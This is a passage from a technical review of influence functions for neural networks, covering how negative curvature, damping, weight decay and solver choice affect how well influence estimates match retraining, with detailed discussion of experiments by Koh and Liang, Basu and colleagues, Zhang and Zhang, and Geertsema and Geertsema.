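Koh and Liang tested whether influence estimates stay accurate despite these problems, using a network small enough to retrain many times. It had seven sets of convolutional layers with smooth tanh activations but only 2,616 parameters, and they trained it on 10% of the standard handwritten-digit images. They used the Adam optimiser for 500,000 steps, with batches of 500. The network had still not converged, since another 500,000 steps on the full training set lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12.

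In Koh and Liang's run, the Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of δ = 0.01. They computed influence with conjugate gradient for one misclassified test image and selected the 100 training images with the most influence on it. For each of these, they deleted the image and continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. The estimated and actual changes in test loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues later rebuilt the network following the same recipe and used an L2 penalty of 0.005 to make the Hessian positive definite.

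This was good evidence that the method could work outside convex models, and it encouraged people to apply it to much larger ones. But the test was favourable in several ways. The network had fewer than half as many parameters as training images, whereas VGG11 has hundreds of times more. The 100 images were the most influential ones, for which agreement is probably easiest. A warm start kept the retrained models close to the original. The extra training also lowers the loss for reasons unrelated to the deleted image, but by roughly the same amount each time, so it barely affects the correlation.

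### Negative curvature that weight decay cannot remove

In principle, strong enough weight decay makes the Hessian positive definite. For a ResNet trained on small colour photographs, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues found that the most negative eigenvalue was about −5, while the weight decay was of the order of 10⁻⁴. To cancel the negative curvature on its own, the weight decay would have to be about 50,000 times stronger, and training with that much would produce a very different model.

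This is compatible with the earlier finding that negative eigenvalues are small relative to the positive ones. An eigenvalue of −5 is small next to 270, the largest eigenvalue of Klochkov and Liu's ResNet-18, though that was a different model trained on different data. But −5 is much larger in magnitude than ordinary values of λ or δ. Damping of 0.01 would change its weight only from −0.2000 to −0.2004. Damping of 6 would make the weight positive, but directions with eigenvalues of 0.001 and 1 would then get weights of 0.167 and 0.143, although their exact weights differ by a factor of 1,000. Bae and colleagues avoid the problem by inverting the Gauss-Newton Hessian, for which any positive δ is enough to make every weight positive.

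Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues kept the full Hessian and changed the solver. They compared influence scores with the changes in loss after training with one example down-weighted. With conjugate gradient, the correlation was always close to zero because the method assumes that the matrix is positive definite. If H has a negative eigenvalue, q(t) has no minimum, and conjugate gradient divides by dᵀHd, which can then be negative or close to zero.

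The conjugate residual method uses the same kind of matrix products but chooses each step to make the residual v − Ht as short as possible, which makes sense whatever the signs of the eigenvalues. The denominator of its step length is a squared length, so it cannot be negative. If H has eigenvalues 2 and −1, and v is (1, 1) in the directions of its eigenvectors, the exact answer is (0.5, −1). The first step of conjugate gradient gives (2, 2) and increases the length of the residual from 1.4 to 4.2, while the first step of conjugate residual gives (0.2, 0.2) and reduces it to 1.3. Both methods reach the exact answer at the second step. However, a network with millions of parameters would need millions of steps, so in practice researchers use an intermediate answer.

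Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues recommend conjugate residual for deep networks, and warn that researchers who use conjugate gradient could mistake a fault in the solver for a fault in influence functions. Conjugate residual does not remove the Hessian's negative eigenvalues, so the solution it approaches still gives negative weights to the corresponding directions.

### Keeping only the large eigenvalues

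Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues proposed inverting the Hessian H only in the directions where its curvature is largest. Their method uses the Arnoldi iteration, a standard way to find the dominant eigenvalues of a large matrix. It starts with a random vector v and computes Hv, H²v and so on, typically 200 times. Each multiplication magnifies the directions with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value. At every step, the method subtracts any overlap with the earlier vectors, which produces a set of perpendicular directions and a small matrix that describes how H acts on them. The eigenvalues of this small matrix approximate the dominant eigenvalues of H. The method keeps the top 10 to 100, projects every gradient onto their eigenvectors, and divides each component by the corresponding eigenvalue.

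Arnoldi gives all other directions a weight of zero, whereas damping still gives flat directions the largest weights, up to about 1/δ. In the three-direction example, the score is 0.10 when only the top eigenvalue is kept, 0.83 with damping and 2.10 with neither. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues interpret Arnoldi's restriction as holding the parameters fixed in the directions that make the Hessian singular, so the estimate describes a model that can move only in the remaining directions.

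The method discards the directions that matter most in the inverse Hessian. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues tried keeping those directions instead and found that it worked less well. They also prove that the discarded directions contribute little to the quadratic approximation of the training objective. This proof gives only limited support for discarding them, because the parameters can move a long way along a flat direction without changing the objective much, and that movement may still change a test prediction.

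Their experiments measured how well high self-influence identifies mislabelled examples, not how well influence estimates agree with retraining. On a rebuilt version of Koh and Liang's small network, where they could compute the Hessian exactly, Arnoldi with enough eigenvalues did better than the exact inverse, which they attribute to the near-zero eigenvalues. On a network with 800,000 parameters and no weight decay, LiSSA took 4,900 seconds to score the examples and reached an average precision of 95%. Arnoldi with 100 eigenvalues took 1.9 seconds, after a one-off computation of several minutes, and reached 93%. Random projections of the gradients, without the Hessian, reached 94%. On a translation model, Arnoldi did better than random projections, with 48% against 31% when both used ten directions.

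Arnoldi keeps the eigenvalues with the largest absolute values, so it removes those near zero but can keep large negative ones. The team also discarded the negative eigenvalues for the fine-tuned image model that ended at a saddle point.

### Exact inversion for deep, narrow networks

These solvers all give approximate results. Rahimi (2026), in *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert*, gives an algorithm that computes the product of the inverse Hessian and a vector exactly, without storing the Hessian or its inverse. It adds auxiliary variables for the quantities that pass between layers, which turns the dense system into a larger one where each layer interacts only with its neighbours. The algorithm then solves this system by passing through the layers once in each direction, much as an ordinary training step does.

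The algorithm's running time grows linearly with the number of layers and with the cube of the number of parameters or activations per layer, whichever is larger. Direct inversion is cubic in both depth and layer size. For 100 layers with 1,000 parameters and at most 1,000 activations each, the algorithm is faster by a factor of about 10,000. Most modern networks have much wider layers, and a single layer with a million parameters would need around 10¹⁸ operations. Rahimi also warns that the factorisation is prone to numerical instability. He proposes the algorithm for speeding up training and reports no experiments on influence. For influence estimates on suitably narrow networks, it could in principle eliminate the solver's error. The amount of damping would still have to be chosen, because the Hessian is generally singular and the algorithm solves the system with a constant added to the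 diagonal.

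## The experiments that linked accuracy to weight decay (2020)

Koh and Liang had checked a single small convolutional network, under conditions that favoured the method. Basu and colleagues tested whether the result held for deeper networks and larger datasets, running the same kind of test on models with between a few dozen and 25.5 million parameters. They concluded that influence estimates in deep learning are fragile. Accuracy depended on depth, width, the solver, the choice of test example and weight decay. In several networks, the estimates agreed far better with retraining when the network had been trained with weight decay. Basu and colleagues limit this last finding to "certain network architectures and datasets", and their results on colour photographs support that restriction.

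### How they tested the estimates

In each experiment, Basu and colleagues trained a network, picked a test example, and estimated how much each training example influenced the loss on that example. They then selected a few training examples, usually those with the highest influence, and removed them one at a time. After each removal, they retrained the network from a warm start for a small fraction of the original training time. Finally, they calculated the correlation between the estimated and actual changes in test loss.

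| Data | Network | Retraining after each removal | Test examples | Training examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (150 flowers) | Small feed-forward networks | 7,500 steps, after 60,000 | The one with the highest loss | Top 16.6% by influence |
| 10% of MNIST (handwritten digits) | Koh and Liang's type, about 2,600 parameters | 30,000 steps, after 500,000 | Several with high loss | Top 100, and 100 around the 30th percentile |
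| MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | Six convolutional networks | 6% of the original steps | Highest loss and median loss | Top 40 |
| ImageNet (1.2 million photographs) | ResNet-50 | 2 epochs, about 5% of the original training | Two at random | Top 50 |

The experiments used few test examples because retraining takes a lot of computation. The third row alone has 33 pairs of correlations, each based on 40 removals, which required up to 1,320 retraining runs.

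### Iris, where the Hessian can be inverted exactly

The first network classified flowers from the Iris dataset into three species, using four measurements of each flower. It had one hidden layer of five units, which makes 43 parameters if every unit has a bias. Basu and colleagues could therefore compute and invert the whole Hessian, so solver error did not affect the comparison.

The Spearman correlation between the influence estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 when this network was trained with weight decay and 0.508 when it was trained without it. The Hessian was singular without weight decay, and damping of δ = 0.001 made it invertible.

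An influence estimate involves two approximations, one for how the parameters change and one for how that change affects the test loss. To test the first, Basu and colleagues compared, for every training example, the length of the parameter change after retraining with the length that the influence function predicted. The predicted lengths were much further from the true ones without weight decay than with it. The result was the same in networks with smooth tanh activations instead of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. The wrong lengths show that the parameter estimate was wrong, so the error did not arise only in the step from parameters to loss. Matching lengths would not have shown that the estimate was right, since two changes of equal length can point in different directions.

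It is harder to say how much of the drop from 0.97 to 0.508 is due to weight decay, because damping changed at the same time. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, who repeated the Iris experiment 50 times, give the original weight decay as λ = 0.005. With the penalty that Basu and colleagues used, this adds 0.01 to every eigenvalue, ten times as much as the damping added for the other network. A direction with no curvature of its own then has these weights in the inverse:

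- With weight decay: 1/0.01 = 100
- Without weight decay, with δ = 0.001: 1/0.001 = 1,000

A direction with a curvature of 1 gets a weight of about 1 with or without weight decay. Relative to the curved directions, the flat ones therefore count ten times as much in the network without weight decay as in the one with it, which can change the ranking of the training examples as well as the size of the estimates. Using δ = 0.01 instead of 0.001 might have closed part of the gap. Trying several values of δ on the same network would have shown whether it does.

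The Spearman correlation also depended on width, falling from 0.82 to 0.56 as the hidden layer grew from 8 units to 50. With one hidden layer, the network has 67 parameters at the smaller width and 403 at the larger. With three classes, 150 flowers can add at most 300 curved directions to the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, so in the wider network this part must be completely flat in more than 100 directions. For the narrower network, this limit doesn't imply any flat directions, but there are still a few because adding the same amount to all three outputs leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

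Depth had a similar effect, with the correlation markedly lower at eight hidden layers. The predicted lengths of the parameter changes also ranked the examples less accurately in deeper networks, with especially large errors beyond five layers. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose steadily over the same range, and Basu and colleagues suggest that high curvature may partly explain the errors.

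The estimate gives the least weight to the direction with the largest eigenvalue, so high curvature does not in itself make the estimate less accurate. High curvature is at best an indirect sign of high leverage, or of curvature that changes between the original parameters and the retrained ones.

Basu and colleagues also used the Iris networks to measure solver error. Estimates computed with LiSSA had lower correlations than those computed with the exact inverse at every depth they tried, and the gap was larger in deeper networks. They used LiSSA for the large networks discussed below, so poor results there may come partly from the solver.

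### The small digit network

Basu and colleagues next moved up to the setting of Koh and Liang's experiment, using a convolutional network of about 2,600 parameters and a tenth of the MNIST images. With weight decay of λ = 0.001, the estimates for the 100 most influential training images agreed well with retraining, as they had in 2017. Without weight decay, the estimates were poor for every test image. In the later comparison on MNIST, the Pearson correlation for the same type of network was 0.95 with weight decay and 0.41 without, and the Spearman correlations were 0.87 and 0.35.

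The correlations began to fall once weight decay (λ) went above 0.01. Basu and colleagues report that threshold only for this architecture, and they did not vary λ in the same way for the larger networks.

Even with weight decay, Spearman correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, so testing on a single image could have made the method look excellent or mediocre. In a separate check, Basu and colleagues used eight test images, two from each of four levels of loss, and reported a Pearson correlation of 0.91 and a Spearman correlation of 0.78. This result is reassuring for the small network and sturdier than most of the others in the study.

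The choice of training images mattered at least as much. For 100 images around the 30th percentile of influence, the correlations were much lower than for the top 100, even with weight decay. The least influential images also gave poor results, no matter how many Basu and colleagues sampled. They conclude that only the estimates for the most influential examples are precise.

Noise in retraining could also explain the low correlations, since the scores of the low-influence images varied less. Suppose the random error in each measured change in loss has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the true changes have a standard deviation of 0.05, even perfect estimates would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.98 with the measurements. If the true changes have a standard deviation of 0.005, the correlation would be only about 0.45. The low correlations do mean that this test cannot reliably confirm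 the ranking of low-influence examples. The experiment does not show whether the estimates themselves are worse for those examples.

### Larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The main comparison covers six architectures. Besides the small convolutional network, there is LeNet, an early digit classifier with 44,000 parameters in this version, and four much deeper networks from the VGG and ResNet families. The weight decay, where there was any, was λ = 0.001 for all of them. The small network is missing from the CIFAR-10 results because it classified those images too poorly. These are the Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss:

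| Network | MNIST, with decay | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with decay | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, all six networks scored higher with weight decay. On CIFAR-10, three of the five scored higher without it, ResNet18 by a wide margin. The same three also had higher Pearson correlations without weight decay (0.79 against 0.67 for VGG13, 0.75 against 0.61 for VGG14 and 0.72 against 0.64 for ResNet18), as did VGG13 on MNIST by a small margin (0.38 against 0.34).

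Other researchers often omit these exceptions when they cite the study. For example, *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) summarises it as showing that influence functions are less accurate in deeper networks, wider networks and networks trained without weight decay. This summary is fair for the Iris experiments, but its claim about weight decay is wrong for most of the CIFAR-10 networks.

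Basu and colleagues often call their correlations significant but, as Epifano and colleagues point out, they reported no statistical tests. A rough calculation can be made by treating the 40 training images as independent draws. A Spearman correlation of 0.42 then has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.65, and one of 0.69 has an interval from about 0.47 to 0.83. The two intervals overlap, and the difference between the two ResNet18 results falls short of the usual 5% threshold. The other two reversals also fall short, as do the gains from weight decay for VGG13, VGG14, ResNet18 and ResNet50 on MNIST, and for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10.

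In the table, only the differences for the small network on MNIST and LeNet on CIFAR-10 clearly pass. LeNet on MNIST comes close, and passes easily on Pearson correlation (0.83 against 0.18). All three differences favour weight decay and involve the two smallest architectures. For the deep networks, the table is not good evidence that weight decay helps or hurts.

The training run also adds uncertainty, beyond the sampling error in the 40 images. Basu and colleagues trained LeNet on MNIST with four different optimisers and found a Spearman correlation of 0.56 ± 0.11, so LeNet's 0.12 without weight decay is well outside that spread. They also varied the random initialisation of LeNet and the small network, and describe the resulting variance as low. The VGG and ResNet results have no comparable check.

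The results without weight decay all come from one test image per network, the one with the highest loss. The results with weight decay also include an image with the median loss, for which the correlation is often different. From the highest-loss image to the median-loss image, LeNet's Pearson correlation on MNIST fell from 0.83 to 0.28, and ResNet18's on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.64 to 0.25. VGG13's on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, at 0.67 and 0.66. Basu and colleagues call the decreases on CIFAR-10 marginal for most architectures, which understates them, since only the VGG13 figures are nearly the same for both images.

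One likely reason for the weaker results is that a well-trained classifier assigns a probability close to one to the correct class of a typical image. The gradient of the loss on that image is then close to zero, so removing a training example barely changes the loss, and noise from retraining makes up more of the measured change. The accuracy of influence estimates is easier to measure on a test image with a very high loss, but such images are hardly representative of those on which people would want to use the method.

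To explain the differences between datasets and architectures, Basu and colleagues suggest that the networks are less over-parameterised on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, that the shape of the loss differs between architectures, and that each architecture may need its own λ. They did not test any of these explanations directly. The first makes more sense if harder images use up more of a network's capacity. The number of examples can't explain it, because CIFAR-10 has slightly fewer training images than MNIST.

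The third explanation is a real limitation of the design. A weight decay of 0.001 might be too weak for one network and about right for another, so comparing it with zero cannot show what well-chosen weight decay would do. This value also adds only 0.002 to the eigenvalues. LiSSA needs its own damping setting, and if that was near the 0.01 that Koh and Liang used, weight decay made little difference to the matrix being inverted. Weight decay would then have acted mostly through training, by changing the model, the image with the highest loss and the 40 most influential training images all at once.

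### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

The worst results came from the datasets with the most classes. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the check with eight test images gave a Pearson correlation of 0.15 and a Spearman correlation of 0.11. This confirmed that the influence estimates failed for this network, whereas the same kind of check had confirmed the good results for the small digit network.

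Some of the top-ranked images still looked reasonable. For one CIFAR-100 test image, four of the five most influential training images resembled it, but for another, none of the five did. Basu and colleagues distinguish between an explanation that people find plausible and one that is faithful to how the model behaves. Similar-looking images make an explanation plausible, but testing whether it is faithful requires a comparison with retraining or some other measure of the model's behaviour.

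On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 to a top-5 accuracy of 92.302%, the share of test images for which the correct class was among its five best guesses. They drew two test photographs at random, a kit fox with a fairly high loss (2.634) and a gila monster, a kind of lizard, with a low one (0.081). For each, they removed the 50 most influential training photographs one at a time and retrained for two epochs. All the correlations were below 0.15. The top-ranked photographs were again a mixture, with those for the kit fox including dingoes and a red wolf but also an iguana and an African elephant.

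These low correlations may not mean that the estimates are useless at this scale, because removing one photograph out of 1.2 million might not alter the model enough to measure. Basu and colleagues considered this possibility after noticing that the results of retraining varied a lot. To check, they trained the original model for two more epochs without removing anything. Its accuracy rose by only 0.034 percentage points, but the loss on one of the two test photographs fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The large fall must belong to the kit fox, since the gila monster's loss started at only 0.081 and a loss cannot drop below zero. Two epochs of ordinary training therefore raised the gila monster's loss by about 80%.

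Koh and Liang's analysis of unfinished training implies that a shift in the test loss is harmful only if it differs between runs, for example because the batches arrive in a different order. The variation between retrained models suggests that the shift did differ. If it varied by even a few per cent of 0.679, that variation could easily exceed the effect of one photograph.

Basu and colleagues suspected that the model had not fully converged. Bae and colleagues raise the same concern about partly trained networks in general, because much of the change after retraining reflects the longer training and not the missing example. To check, Basu and colleagues measured the size of the gradient, which should be near zero at a minimum of the loss. It was 20.18, compared with 15.89 for a standard pretrained ResNet-50, so their model was not unusual. The measurement is less informative than it looks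 because they averaged the size of the gradient over batches of 128 images, and individual batches can have large gradients even at an exact minimum, where the gradients cancel out over the whole dataset.

The ImageNet experiment therefore doesn't show whether the estimates were inaccurate or the target was noisy. A perfect influence estimate might also have scored below 0.15. This noise is now a common criticism of leave-one-out retraining. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes the influence of single examples as very noisy, and Sindlinger and colleagues give sensitivity to randomness in retraining as one reason to question leave-one-out retraining as a target.

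Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of examples from large models instead, since a bigger change should stand out from the noise. In their first tests, the estimates on Iris were accurate for small groups but poor for larger ones. For ResNet-18, the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100, depending on group size. In logistic regression, by contrast, influence estimates had ranked group effects well even for groups containing up to a quarter of the training data. Removing more examples makes the true effect easier to measure, but it also moves the model further from the parameters at which the linear approximation holds, and in a deep network that approximation may fail at much smaller group sizes.

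## Why weight decay changes accuracy, from wide-network theory to exact tests (2021 to 2026)

Basu and colleagues found that influence estimates were more accurate with weight decay in the small networks they tested, but their experiments could not show why. Weight decay can affect an estimate directly by adding λ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, as damping does. Unlike damping, it can also affect the estimate indirectly, because training ends at different parameters, where the loss has different gradients and curvature.

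### A model with one weight

Suppose a classifier has a single weight w and its loss on every training example is log(1 + e⁻ʷ). This loss keeps falling as w grows, so it has no minimum at any finite w. Without weight decay, the same is true of any network that classifies all its training examples correctly and can scale up its outputs, because larger outputs always lower the cross-entropy. Training such a network therefore never reaches the zero gradient that the influence formula requires.

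A penalty of (λ/2)w² creates a minimum, at the point where 1/(1 + eʷ) = λw:

| λ | Final w | Curvature of the loss there | Curvature with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (10 if training stops there) | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 0.0052 | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.0325 | 0.0425 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.237 |

At λ = 0.01, the penalty contributes less than a quarter of the curvature. The rest comes from the loss, because the penalty kept w from drifting out to where the loss is almost flat. With ten training examples, deleting one moves w by −0.083, and the influence formula gives −0.079.

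This also changes how much damping distorts the estimate. At w = 10, damping of 0.01 is about 220 times the curvature of the loss, so it shrinks the estimate by roughly that factor. At λ = 0.01, the same damping shrinks the estimate by only a fifth. This difference may explain some of the advantage that Basu and colleagues saw in networks trained with weight decay, although they did not measure this effect.

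In a real network, the indirect effect can also lower the curvature. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian during training. Gradient descent with learning rate η becomes unstable in directions where the curvature exceeds 2/η, and the largest eigenvalue tends to rise until it hovers around that limit. The weight decay penalty adds λ to the curvature, so the obvious guess is that the largest eigenvalue of the loss alone will hover at 2/η − λ.

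For η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, that guess is 99.98, but in a fully connected network trained on 5,000 small colour photographs, the eigenvalue settled at about 80. The indirect effect was therefore about 20, a thousand times the direct one. In convolutional networks, weight decay mainly slowed the climb and damped the oscillations around the limit. Saether and colleagues attribute the difference to geometry. Each weight-decay step pulls the parameters towards zero, and in the fully connected network this pull also reduced the largest eigenvalue enough to stop its growth early.

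The experiment did not compute influence or track the small eigenvalues, which matter much more to an influence estimate than the largest one. A fall in the largest eigenvalue from 100 to 80 only raises the weight of its direction in the inverse from 0.01 to 0.0125.

### Wide networks as ridge regression

In *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Zhang and Zhang (2021) looked for a theoretical explanation of Basu and colleagues' findings. They analysed a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units, training the first layer of weights and fixing the second at random values of +1 or −1. The loss is half the sum of squared errors, and every input has norm 1.

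As m grows, each unit's weights have to move less and less to fit the data. In the limit, the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients of its output at initialisation. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of these gradients for two inputs, and it measures how far a training step on one input moves the prediction for the other. For this network it has a closed form:

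K(x, x′) = xᵀx′ (π − arccos(xᵀx′)) / 2π

The kernel equals 0.5 for an input paired with itself and 0 for two perpendicular inputs. The trained network predicts kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y for a test input, where K is the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of training examples, k lists the kernel values between the test input and each training example, and y holds the training labels. This is ridge regression with the kernel in place of the original features.

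Zhang and Zhang penalise the distance of the weights from their initial values, (λ/2)‖W − W(0)‖², whereas ordinary weight decay penalises their distance from zero. Both penalties add λI to the Hessian. But the linear approximation relies on the weights staying close to their initial values, and ordinary weight decay would eventually move each unit's weights by about their whole initial size, however wide the network. The results therefore extend to ordinary weight decay only by analogy.

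### How much of the effect the estimate captures

Two propositions compare the Hessian-based estimate with the true effect of deleting example i. Let rᵢ be the error on that example, meaning the prediction minus the label, and let r₋ᵢ be the error after training without it. Let r_test be the trained model's error on the test example, and let α be the i-th entry of kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹. In the limit of infinite width, the change in test loss is

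estimate = α · r_test · rᵢ

true change = α · r_test · r₋ᵢ + ½α² r₋ᵢ²

The second term of the true change is small when α is well below 1, which Zhang and Zhang expect in general, but the term can matter for a test example that closely resembles the deleted one. Apart from this term, the two expressions differ only in that the estimate uses the error of a model that has already fitted example i, while the true change uses the error of a model trained without it.

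A standard result for kernel ridge regression connects the two errors: rᵢ = (1 − Aᵢ) r₋ᵢ, where Aᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of K(K + λI)⁻¹. Since K(K + λI)⁻¹ = I − λ(K + λI)⁻¹, it follows that

estimate = λ[(K + λI)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ × main term of the true change

This form of the factor follows directly from Zhang and Zhang's equations, though they do not write it this way. Aᵢ is the example's leverage, so the factor is the same (1 − h) correction as in ridge regression, here applied to a neural network.

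If all the training inputs are perpendicular, K = 0.5I and the factor is λ/(0.5 + λ) for every example. The estimate then captures 2% of the main term at λ = 0.01, 50% at λ = 0.5 and 91% at λ = 5. With a weak penalty, a very wide network can fit each label almost independently of the others, so its training errors and influence estimates are all close to zero.

In this limit, the model is linear and the loss is squared error, so the curvature of the loss is the same wherever training ends. The penalty therefore has no indirect effect on curvature, unlike in the one-weight example. It still changes the errors that remain after training, and those errors make the estimate too small.

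### Rankings survive only if the shrinkage is even

Basu and colleagues scored their estimates by correlation, and applying the same factor of 0.02 to every example would not lower a correlation. A uniform loss of scale therefore cannot explain their results, but differences in leverage between examples can.

For instance, suppose a training set contains one isolated input and ten copies of another input, possibly with different labels, and that the two inputs are perpendicular. The formula above gives the share of the main term that the estimate captures for each:

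| λ | Isolated example | One of the ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

If deleting the isolated example has ten times the effect of deleting one of the copies, the influence estimate at λ = 0.01 is more than four times as large for the copy as for the isolated example. At λ = 5, the estimate is larger for the isolated example, by nearly the correct factor of ten. Stronger regularisation improves the ranking here by making the leverages more equal.

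Zhang and Zhang prove a related result for data drawn from several tight clusters. Their upper bound on the relative error falls as a cluster's share of the data rises, so estimates should be worst for examples from sparse regions. They also found larger errors on real images where the training data was less dense, whether λ was large or small. The theorem requires a large penalty, however. For clusters with a radius of 0.001, as in their simulated data, λ must exceed about 7% of the largest eigenvalue of K, and that eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of examples.

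This pattern is inconvenient because people often use influence functions to find unusual examples. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows the same failure in ordinary linear regression. In one of its examples, deleting the point with the highest leverage changes the test prediction most, but influence ranks a different point first. The paper warns that estimates with a high overall correlation can still mislead about extreme examples.

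Rubinstein and Hopkins took a test image of a car, labelled it "truck" and added it to the training set of a logistic regression with a mild L2 penalty. They estimated how much removing this planted image would change the model's prediction for the same image, and repeated the test with other images. Ordinary influence estimates tended to be too small, while estimates corrected for leverage came much closer to the actual change. A search for planted examples that relies on ordinary influence can therefore miss those the model has fitted most closely.

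### What the wide-network experiments tested

Zhang and Zhang also proved that, apart from the small second term, the relative error of the Hessian-based estimate is at least e/(e + λ), where e is the smallest eigenvalue of K. For perpendicular inputs, this bound matches the exact shortfall of 98%, 50% and 9% at the three penalties above. With near-duplicates in the data, e is close to zero and the bound becomes nearly uninformative, even when the actual error is large. For example, two identical inputs give e = 0, but with a weak penalty each has a leverage of about a half, so the estimate misses about half the effect. The corresponding upper bound uses the largest eigenvalue and is usually close to 1, so it rules out very little.

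They experimented on 5,000 training images from two classes of handwritten digits and on 5,000 photographs of cars and planes. They varied λ from 1/16 to 16 and report that the lower bound tracked the mean error of the Hessian-based estimate well. Because their loss is a sum over the examples, these penalties correspond to about 0.00001 to 0.003 for an averaged loss, a range that includes common weight decay settings.

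Their most striking correlations come from a different method, the kernel formula for retraining without the example, which already includes the leverage correction. For networks with 80,000 hidden units, they compared predicted and actual changes in test loss for the 40 most influential training images. The Pearson correlation was above 0.99 on both datasets, and the Spearman correlations were 0.97 for digits and 0.96 for photographs. With 10,000 units, the Spearman correlations fell to 0.93 and 0.86. These results support treating a wide network as kernel regression, but they are not evidence that inverting the Hessian gives accurate influence estimates.

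The guarantee behind the kernel formula also requires impractically wide networks. The required width grows at least as the eighth power of the number of examples, and 5,000 to the eighth power is about 4 × 10²⁹. In the experiments, the approximation works at much smaller widths, at least for networks with one hidden layer and two-class data. In deeper networks of ordinary width, the features change during training, which the theory does not account for.

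### Influence as sensitivity times residual

Geertsema and Geertsema reach a similar conclusion without assuming a wide network. They ask how a prediction would change if the label of training example j moved by a small amount, and call the answer J. They prove that the influence of example j on a prediction is J multiplied by that example's residual, which here means its label minus the model's prediction:

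influence = J × residual

Influence here means the effect of giving the example more weight. The identity is exact for squared error, logistic loss and Poisson regression, at any stationary point with an invertible Hessian. It also holds if both sides use the same substitute for the Hessian, such as a damped Gauss-Newton matrix. For multi-class classifiers, influence is a sum of such products, one for each class.

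The identity explains why close fitting makes influence estimates small. In kernel ridge regression, J for a test prediction is the α in Zhang and Zhang's formulas. As λ approaches zero, J approaches a finite value while the residuals vanish, so the influence estimate vanishes too. The true effect of a deletion is J times the error of a model trained without the example, and that error need not vanish. Together, the two papers imply that weight decay reduces this underestimation partly by preventing the model from fitting its labels perfectly.

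The argument requires J to stay bounded, which cross-entropy without weight decay does not guarantee. In the one-weight model, both the residual and the curvature shrink as w grows. J is inversely proportional to the curvature, so it grows as fast as the residual falls, and the estimated change in w approaches a constant. Damping limits J, so the estimate shrinks toward zero instead. With ten examples and w = 10, the estimated change in w from deleting one example is about −0.1 without damping and −0.0005 with damping of 0.01.

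### Exact tests, on labels instead of deletions

Geertsema and Geertsema tested J on networks with one hidden layer of smooth tanh units. They set λ = 0.01 throughout and trained until the gradient of the whole objective had a norm of about one millionth or less. They then changed one training label, retrained from a warm start to the same tolerance, and compared the shift in each prediction with the shift J predicted. They made 100 such changes for each of five random seeds, or 20 for the handwritten digits, where retraining took longer.

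A strict stopping rule is needed because one label among a million barely affects the gradient. If training stops while the remaining gradient is as large as that effect, the error in the retrained model can be as large as the change being studied.

The score was R², which is 1 if the predicted shifts are exactly right and 0 if they do no better than always predicting the average shift. Unlike a correlation, it penalises errors of scale. The median scores were:

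| Data | Training examples | Parameters | R² of J, exact Hessian | R² of J, Gauss-Newton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman #1 (simulated regression) | 2,000 | 769 | 0.998 | 0.928 |
| MAGIC Gamma (telescope signals) | 14,265 | 769 | 1.000 | 0.949 |
| HIGGS (simulated particle collisions) | 1,000,000 | 3,841 | 0.991 | 0.956 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2,000 | about 41,000 | 0.924 | 0.739 |

These are the best results so far for a method that inverts the Hessian of a neural network, and they cover both the size and the order of the effect. They suggest that the inversion can be accurate in a non-convex model if training reaches a stationary point, the penalty makes the Hessian positive definite and the solver introduces almost no error.

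J was also accurate for a larger change. In a dataset of California house prices, the 965 most expensive areas share one capped value. Geertsema and Geertsema raised all the capped labels in the training set at once, by up to 50%. R² across the held-out areas was 0.977 for the largest increase.

Influence had a negative R² on all four datasets when used to predict the effects of the single label changes. This is not evidence against using it to estimate the effects of deletion, which is what it was designed for. Influence multiplies by the residual, which changes the size of each predicted shift and reverses its direction when the residual has the wrong sign.

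The accuracy of deletion estimates also depends on leverage, so the scores for J do not directly establish it. Average leverage is at most about 0.004 for HIGGS and 0.05 for MAGIC, so most deletion estimates should be good for those datasets. The upper bound is 0.38 for the simulated regression, and the digits model has more parameters than examples. In both cases, deletion estimates could be much less accurate than the scores for J indicate.

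On the three tabular datasets, the smallest eigenvalues of the exact Hessian were 0.00087, 0.00011 and 0.000096, which are positive only because the weight decay penalty added λ = 0.01 to each. Without the penalty they would be about −0.009, −0.010 and −0.010, so the loss alone curves downwards in some directions at these parameters. At a minimum of the penalised objective, no eigenvalue of the loss alone can be below −λ. Complete training therefore brings the model to parameters where a small λ is enough to offset the negative curvature. The ResNet with an eigenvalue of −5 and weight decay of around 10⁻⁴ cannot have been at such a minimum.

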